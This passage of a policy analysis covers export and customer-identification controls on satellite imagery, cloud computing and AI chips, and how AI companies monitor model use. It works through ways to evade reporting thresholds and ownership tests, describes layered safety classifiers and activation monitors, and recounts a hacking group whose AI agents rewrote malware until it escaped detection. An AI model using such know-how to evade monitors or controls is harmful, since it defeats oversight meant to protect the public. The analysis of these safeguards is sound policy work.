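Satellite operators can do the most about resellers. Ukrainian officials and others suggested to Wood that Ukraine's military could see orders before satellites carried them out, or that only buyers on an approved list could order images of the country. An approved list would be more effective, because a front company would have to prove it was legitimate before its first order. But it would also shut out small newspapers and aid groups that were not yet on the list. A less disruptive step would be to hold back only repeated orders for the same military site until the reseller proved who wanted them. Operators already have the information they need to spot these orders.

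Better vetting in America does not stop foreign operators from selling images, and may send customers to them. Xrtech, a Dubai distributor that says it works with the Chinese state operator Siwei, advertises images from more than 130 satellites "with no export license delays", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

China could stop these sales. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), an analysis in *Articles of War*, a publication of West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that governments should therefore write wartime limits into satellite licences. But the treaty does not specify which customers a government must turn away, and China has shown little interest in protecting American bases.

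Sellers can also disguise the source of an image, which makes it harder to know which government to pressure. *Flying under the radar* (Hendrickx, 2026) found that the Russian startup Novyy Kosmos was selling radar images from two Chinese satellites under the names Okulus-01 and Okulus-02. Soon after Hendrickx published the first part of his findings, the company removed all information about Okulus-01 from its user guide.

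China could have used export controls to stop the sale of TEE-01B, but only before the handover. Iran still relies on Emposat's stations to send commands and receive pictures, so Emposat could cut it off, much as an operator can refuse an order. Emposat has denied knowing that Iran was using its stations, according to a report cited by the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2026). This denial is hard to reconcile with the leaked agreement, unless Emposat dealt only with Earth Eye and never asked who the satellite's new owner was. The State Department did not include Emposat in its May sanctions.

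## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning computing power and storage rented over the internet, identify their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who rented computers to train large AI models. A reseller can hide the user of a rented computer as easily as the buyer of a satellite picture. Commerce appears never to have adopted the proposal, but its text set out in detail how a government might trace a service through a reseller to the end user.

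### The two executive orders

President Trump signed the first order the day before he left office. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) explained that foreign hackers rented American servers, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before officials could get information through legal process. It added that foreign resellers made it easier for hackers to get servers and avoid detection. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, although the White House announcement (O'Brien, 2021) said the order "closes" this loophole. Commerce asked for comments two months after that deadline and published a proposal more than two years later.

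President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the reports on training and the identity checks by foreign resellers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a single rule to carry out both orders.

The proposal counted a service as IaaS if customers could run software of their choice on it, as they can on a rented server or a cluster of AI chips. Access to a developer's hosted model through an API would probably have fallen outside the rule, because the customer runs no software of their own there. A foreigner who rented a server to run a downloaded open-weight model would have had to give a name, but the reporting requirement covered only training.

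### What the cloud company had to find out

Under the proposal, each company had to write a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. The programme had to let the company form "a reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer was, using documents or other evidence, and set out when the company would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. The company had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It also had to record the IP address and time of each login, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

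The checks extended to a customer's beneficial owners, because a respectable-looking company can have a hidden owner. Beneficial owners were individuals who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. The rule did not apply to accounts where the customer and all its beneficial owners were American.

Suppose five foreign investors each own 20% of a company registered in Delaware. None of them reaches the 25% ownership threshold, and the company counts as American because it was set up under US law. The cloud provider would have to identify the investors only if one of them had substantial control. Commerce had not defined that term and asked the public to comment on it.

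Commerce has little direct power over foreign resellers, so the proposal put the responsibility on their American suppliers. A supplier could deal only with foreign resellers whose identification programmes met the same minimum standards. It had to give Commerce a list of these resellers, certify their programmes every year and provide a copy of any programme within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that a reseller was not following its programme, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

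### A training run rented through a reseller

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a large model. It rents 5,000 AI chips for 60 days from a reseller in Singapore, which gets them from an American cloud company. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the rental costs $14.4 million.

| Company | Whom it must identify | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller in Singapore | The Brazilian company and its beneficial owners | The training run, to the American company within 15 days |
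| The American cloud company | The reseller and its beneficial owners | The reseller's report, to Commerce within 30 days of the deal |

If the Brazilian company signs on 1 March, the reseller's report is due by 16 March and the American company's by 31 March. The report must identify the Brazilian company, estimate the number of computing operations, give the start and end dates, name the type of chip, and describe how the company will protect the finished model from theft. The American company does not itself have to check the Brazilian company.

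The duty to report would depend on "knowledge", which Commerce defined much as export law does. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A reseller that never asks why a customer wants 5,000 chips could therefore be found to have knowledge. But if it asks and the customer falsely but plausibly claims to need them for weather forecasting, the reseller may not have knowledge. Companies would have to tell Commerce what tools they use to detect training runs, but the proposal set no standard for those tools.

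The duty also covered only models that met technical conditions Commerce had yet to publish, which might include the amount of computing used in training. Suppose Commerce had set the limit at 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds, so the training run uses:

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.18 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

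That is just over the limit. But the Brazilian company could rent the chips for 20 days from each of three resellers, saving the unfinished model before each switch. Each reseller would then handle about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the limit. A reseller that knew the whole plan would have to report it, because the rule covered any deal that could result in such a model. If all three resellers used the same American supplier, that supplier would have the best chance of noticing that the rentals were connected.

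The check can also fail if the customer deceives the reseller. The Brazilian company might use a front company in Singapore with genuine registration papers and someone posing as its owner. If the reseller checks the papers carefully and believes them, it has complied with the rule. It then reports the front company's name, and the American company passes that name on to Commerce.

A complicit reseller is harder to deal with, because it can have a good written programme for identifying customers and ignore it. Commerce could assess the American supplier and request an audit of its programme, but the proposal gave it no such power over the reseller. The supplier can see that one reseller is using 5,000 chips for weeks and could ask who the end user is, but it may lose a $14.4 million order if the answer is bad. A dishonest reseller could also lie about the end user, as Obaidullah Syed did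 before his company became a Maxar partner.

The penalties gave suppliers a reason to ask anyway. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For this rental, that could be nearly $29 million, whereas a satellite company that ignores a two-week limited-operations directive faces at most $140,000. Wilful violations could also bring a $1 million fine or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

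A second reseller would make the user even harder to trace. In explaining the rule, Commerce described a foreign reseller as one with an account at an American provider. If the Singapore company sold to another reseller in Malaysia, it would have to identify the Malaysian company, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to identify the Malaysian company's customers. The proposed rule itself used looser wording that might have covered those customers. Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, and its cost estimate assumed that they would comply.

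### What identifying a customer can control

An identity check is an access-based control. The records show who is paying and where they log in from, but not what the machines are doing. The training reports were closer to a control on use, but filing one did not stop the training, and Commerce could only ask for more information or use other powers.

Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud infrastructure for cyberattacks, or of supplying it to people who used it that way. It could also prohibit or restrict accounts for everyone in a country where a significant number of people used or supplied it for cyberattacks. Before acting, the department would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate customers. It would also have to publish its reasons,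 and each measure would expire after 365 days unless the department extended it.

A bar on a whole country would be as blunt as shutter control. But neither that nor a bar on a single customer would be a general control on AI. A foreign company that trained a dangerous model but had no part in cyberattacks could not be barred individually.

A bar would also have been slow to take effect. Commerce said in its explanation of the rule that a bar would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule's text gave providers at least 180 days to comply. The longer period may be a drafting mistake, because the 180-day wait in Trump's order ran from the final rules on identity checks, not from each decision to bar someone. If it was intended, the Brazilian company could have completed three 60-day training runs before losing access.

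Identity checks are more useful for keeping customers cut off. Without them, a customer whose account is closed can open another under a new name the same day. In the earlier invented example, a provider ended 72 uses, but 70% of them later resumed, leaving about 22 prevented. Suppose most of the returning customers had opened new accounts, and identity checks stopped enough of them to cut the share that resumed to 50%. The number prevented would rise to 36. The 20 uses that the provider never detected would continue.

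Commerce also offered an exemption based on monitoring customers' behaviour instead of checking their identity. A provider could skip the identification programme if Commerce approved its system for detecting signs of cyberattacks and responding to them, for example by suspending accounts. This is much closer to a use-based control. It works better for cyberattacks, because victims complain, than for AI training, which looks much the same to the provider whatever the model is for. Exempt providers still had to report training runs.

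### Objections from the industry

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal, partly because of its cost. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks have stricter duties, so their costs probably overstate what cloud providers would spend. But Commerce assumed that each provider would check only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. A provider with 100,000 new foreign customers a year would spend $3.9 million at Commerce's estimate of $39 per check, or $50 million at the banks' lowest figure of $500.

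Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell IaaS.

Neither figure includes sales lost to foreign competitors. The coalition argued that the checks would drive customers away from American companies, and commenters in 2021 had said the same about the power to bar customers. Commerce replied that it would consider the competitive harm before barring anyone, but that does not address the loss of customers who leave because they dislike the identity checks.

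The coalition also objected on privacy grounds that a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without collecting information from everyone, including Americans. It compared the result to needing "a license to use the Internet". The law firm Wiley had warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the first order could expand the government's ability to track internet users. The coalition noted that Commerce counted "proxy services" as IaaS, which might include the virtual private networks people use to protect their privacy.

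Commerce made some concessions on privacy. It dropped the national identification numbers that Trump's order had called for and required companies to restrict access to the records. Most records would stay with the company unless investigators obtained them through legal process. But Commerce expected companies to collect the basic information from all prospective customers, even though they had to verify only the foreign ones. This largely concedes the coalition's point. The training reports would also have sent customers' payment details and internet addresses directly to the government.

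The most damaging objection was that the checks might not work. The coalition quoted a September 2023 report by the President's telecommunications security advisers, who concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. Commerce acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, but argued that cyberattacks were very costly and that customer records would help investigators trace them.

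The advisers' conclusion is convincing about hackers, who may need only a cheap server for a few hours and can rent it with a stolen identity, but less convincing about customers training large models. Few customers rent 5,000 chips for two months, and even a $4,500 review would add only 0.03% to the $14.4 million price. A rule limited to very large rentals would have avoided most of the cost and intrusion while still covering the customers whose identity matters most for AI.

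The coalition wanted to let providers rely on customers' own statements about the models they were training. That would be cheap, but it would not catch a customer who lies.

### The proposal's status in December 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports, so Commerce would need a different legal basis for them. Trump's own 2021 order remained as a basis for the identity checks. Biden had also built on the 2021 order in another order in January 2025, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Commerce could probably still require checks on the customers of resellers, because the 2021 order covers foreigners who sublet computing power.

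AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign that Commerce has adopted it since. The department's new licence rule for AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but it does so through export controls and does not change the status of the 2024 proposal.

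## The 2026 US licence rule for renting AI chips through foreign data centres

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence before a foreign data centre can use advanced American AI chips to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Unlike the 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, the rule relies on control over chip exports, and it also covers later decisions about who may rent the chips.

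### Renting chips that a company could not buy

American controls on AI chips used to apply only to the hardware itself. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. For example, the chip stayed in Malaysia while a customer in Beijing sent it data and programs over the internet and got back a trained model.

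This gap dates from January 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. It repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS saw no export because the customer received no chip or controlled software.

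Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation discussed in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions support him. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) warns that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier deals were legal. Operators who relied on the opinions may therefore still face questions.

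Renting a chip abroad is different from smuggling it into China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. That diversion would have been illegal under the old rules too.

### The steps before November

BIS had already tried to stop Chinese companies from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. In January 2025 that requirement became part of a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later BIS announced it would not enforce the new system, and exporters began asking whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

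Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian-owned company. BIS also told legitimate data centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

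BIS had begun to ask about remote users in January, when it changed its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. As a condition of a licence, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required the company receiving the chips to use know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant also had to give BIS a list of remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company was.

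The rule also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each shipment, and it limited exports of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. All these conditions applied only to exporters seeking a licence to ship to China, so they did not cover a data centre in Malaysia that rented chips to the same Chinese users.

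The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls directly to remote access. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told colleagues that the existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The bill passed the House but has not become law. Without it, BIS has to control remote access indirectly, through its power over the chips.

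The administration had been working on such a rule since at least August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, before any public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

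### When a data centre needs a licence

The rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will give restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Restricted companies therefore include a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but not a Singaporean company that opens an office in Beijing.

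"Knowledge" is as broad in this rule as in the 2024 proposal, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

Access can also be indirect. If a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a second reseller that serves a Chinese company, the Chinese company's use still counts. The 2024 proposal left it unclear whether anyone had to look beyond the first reseller. The new rule covers the whole chain, but only if the supplier knows, or has good reason to suspect, who is at the end of it.

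The computing power is "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The total can include chips in several "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

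It is less clear whether the total combines different customers. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", which suggests adding them up, while Wiley's refers to "an entity", which suggests counting each one separately. Adding them up could require a licence for a data centre with many small, unrelated Chinese customers and no large one.

BIS will decide on licence applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal. It made one exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

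A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files monthly reports, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers still applies to them.

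The following invented cases involve newly shipped Nvidia H100 chips in data centres that are not linked to other data centres. None of the customers runs a recommender system.

| Data centre | Customer | Licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | A Malaysian company renting 100 chips | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | A German company renting 1,000 chips | No, but the exporter must report |
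| American-owned, in Malaysia | A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Chinese company renting 500 chips | No |
| American-owned, in the United States | A Chinese company renting 5,000 chips | No, because nobody exports the chips |

### How many chips reach the threshold

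Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with, which determines how precise each operation is. If the chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Without the multiplication, a chip could appear twice as powerful just by working with numbers half as long. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made TPP the basis of American chip controls.

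Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so it gives the same result. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia sells related chips in racks of 72, so fewer than five racks would reach the threshold. The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a customer just under the threshold will be able to do more each year.

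Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $13.3 million a year. That is too few chips to train a leading model quickly. The Brazilian company's training run in the earlier example, which took 60 days on 5,000 chips, would take about 13 months on 760. But a company could use them to train smaller models, run experiments or serve a finished model to customers.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a year, using about 274,000 chip-days, without anyone needing a licence. Renting 5,000 for a week would require a licence, although it uses only 35,000 chip-days. The threshold makes sense if the aim is to prevent fast, large training runs, but it does much less to limit the total computing that Chinese companies can rent.

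### From a rule on chips to a rule on use

Export law lets BIS control what happens to a chip after delivery, because a "transfer" can mean a change in end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the chip does not move. If a Thai data centre got a licence for 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it would need a new licence. The requirement also applies to someone who bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

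Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The new rule removes that exemption for these chips, so building them into a foreign-made server does not take them outside American control.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The government cannot take back the chips or turn them off, but it can make it hard for the operator to get more.

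The effect of this threat depends on the operator's plans. Suppose an operator earns $17.5 million a year by renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and expects new American chips to bring in another $100 million a year. Ignoring other costs, it should drop the Chinese customer if the chance of losing the new chips is above 17.5%. An operator that rents everything to Chinese companies and does not plan to expand has much less reason to obey, at least until its chips become obsolete.

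Like a satellite company, a foreign data centre operator can refuse a customer's next request. Washington can order a licensed American satellite company to stop, but it has far less direct power over a Malaysian operator, so it relies on the operator's need for American chips. That leverage is closer to the pressure that government contracts put on satellite companies in 2026 than to a direct order.

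Most of the rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it rents. The recommender exception is closer to a use-based control, because it depends on what the chips are doing. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips to choose videos for its users, but the data centre would need a licence before the company could use them to train a large language model. The operator can count the chips, but to tell which of these the customer is doing, it would need to inspect the customer's work or trust what the customer said.

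### Ways around the limit

A Chinese company could stay below the threshold with each operator by renting from several. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, it would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold, but no operator would supply more than 11.1 million TPP. The rule on linked data centres may not help if the operators don't know about each other.

Splitting the chips this way makes it harder to train a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It matters much less for running a finished model, since each site can serve different customers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, expects Chinese developers to train models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule is therefore likely to do more to stop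 large training runs than to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models.

Shell companies are a problem for the headquarters test. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese developer is restricted, but a data centre might not discover the Chinese owner behind a nominee. If the owner is hidden well enough, even a supplier that has checked carefully may lack the "knowledge" that triggers the rule. Customer identification programmes like those in the 2024 proposal have the same weakness. Genuine minority ownership is harder still to address, since a company can have large Chinese shareholders without a Chinese parent.

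Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but to learn who is using them they also need customer records and usually the host government's help. The Megaspeed case suggests how slow this can be. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported by Tang, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected sites with Singapore police the next month. In November 2026 the departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". If investigating one suspected smuggler takes more than two years, BIS is unlikely to be able to check the customers of every large data centre abroad.

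Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use the chips there from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) pointed out in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*. American authorities could inspect or shut down such a data centre much more easily than one in Malaysia. But the proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers never took effect, so the government may not know who is renting those chips. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap if it covers access to chips inside the country.

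A company that can no longer rent chips may try harder to smuggle them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. But they acknowledge that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and that the figures include ordinary servers. The high average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia is better evidence that many contained AI chips, but it doesn't establish the total.

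### The cost to other countries and the government's case

Data centres in the five countries will bear much of the rule's cost, including those with no Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and that some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

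These reports suggest that losing future supplies is a credible threat, since companies reacted before BIS had punished anyone. They don't show how much of the reaction came from the restriction on Chinese customers, because the licence requirement for the five countries began the same day and Nvidia was already under scrutiny over Megaspeed. That scrutiny had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign the week before, though he has since returned. Some of the halted shipments may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

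The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips or downgrade its status under export law. Malaysia has said that it welcomes data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". But it might resent an American rule that determines which customers a Malaysian company can serve in Malaysia, especially when nearby American-owned competitors don't need a licence to import their chips.

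BIS argues that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls, because companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to buy the chips but could rent thousands without one. The agency fears that they could use this computing power to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This concern applies wherever the chips are, because a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful in Beijing.

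The government also has a reasonable answer to doubts about enforcement. Training a leading model quickly takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Few operators have clusters that large, and by breaking the rule they would risk losing access to the next generation of American hardware, which they will probably want. The rule can therefore miss many small rentals and still make the largest training runs slower and more expensive. It would do much less to stop a company that needs only a few hundred chips for a cyberattack or a small specialised model.

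Diplomacy may weaken the rule more than any of these evasions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump said this on the day BIS released the rule, as he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Because BIS decides each application separately, the administration could loosen the restriction without changing the rule, by granting licences generously.

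The rule also removed the export classification for model weights, the parameters of a trained model. BIS had introduced that classification in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. It had never enforced the framework, so the removal made little practical difference. The government now has a specific licence rule for renting the chips that train a model, but no longer has one for the weights. It still has the broader export powers over finished models that it used in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's Claude models offline.

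## How AI companies monitor use of their models and cut customers off

A company that hosts its own AI model can check each request and refuse those for forbidden uses, which a data centre that rents out chips can't do. But the purpose of a request often isn't clear from the request itself, so Anthropic and OpenAI now also vet customers who want to do the most sensitive kinds of work.

### What the policies forbid

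Customers accept a usage policy as part of their contract. Its rules are easiest to enforce when the material itself is illegal. Anthropic made 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material or exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page. In 12,614 cases, software had matched a file to known illegal material, so nobody had to judge the user's intent.

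Rules on cybersecurity are harder to enforce because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. When Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it published the four categories its classifiers use for cybersecurity requests. These classifiers are separate AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
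| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing programs that exploit a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

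Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these techniques because it judges that attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. It also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. The 2020 satellite rule similarly exempts satellites whose pictures a foreign supplier could match. Each time a competitor releases a better model, Anthropic has less reason to stop Fable 5 from finding the flaws that the new model can find.

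### From signing up to a ban

AI companies first check customers when they open an account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban, and the company also refuses some customers because of who owns them. OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to require a government photo ID from a permitted country. Paying customers also provide billing details, which are harder to fake in bulk than email addresses.

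Software then checks the requests and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a second model, specially trained on OpenAI's safety policy, classifies the kind of risk the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the main model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If the monitoring detects a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

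*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar design for Anthropic's models. A simple statistical test of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and those it flags go to a combination of classifiers that evaluate the request and the answer together. Running these classifiers on every exchange would take much more computation.

A flagged request doesn't always lead to a ban. The mildest response is a delay, and a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken the rules, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. This is similar to selling a customer a blurred satellite picture instead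 of refusing the sale.

OpenAI also looks at an account's behaviour over time. For instance, repeated attempts to combine several exploits into one attack may lead to closer automated review, and sometimes to human review. The company can then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, restrict access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

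Business customers normally get a warning before they lose access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company returns an error and emails a warning when an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If such requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

If OpenAI cuts off a software company that uses its models, all of that company's users lose access too. The software company can attach an identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address, so that OpenAI can block just one user. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI can see from the identifier which requests came from the same user, but not who the user is. It therefore asks the software company to stop blocked users from opening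 new accounts, and depends on it much as a satellite company depends on its resellers.

### An investigation into Russian espionage

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how human investigators handle the most serious cases. They get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They then study what the user did, try to identify them, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

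Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation of a group the company calls GTG-20006. The group used AI to research its targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' computers and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They could also see that the group had spent several days working out how a drone's vision system was built.

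One of the operators spoke Russian, and the methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Public reports had linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Anthropic disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

The case study does not explain what first drew the investigators' attention, or how long the group had been using Claude. The cut-off came too late for some victims, since the group had already copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Banning the group also could not take away the malware that Claude had helped to write.

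In another case in the same report, criminals stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from its rightful owner, however carefully the provider checked that owner's identity.

Investigators sometimes need evidence from outside the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked malware developers to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the developers had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

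### Bans, appeals and classifier tests

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the six months before that (August 2025 edition). These totals are a poor measure of how much dangerous use Anthropic stops, because they count hackers, spammers and people in unsupported countries together, and one person can open many accounts.

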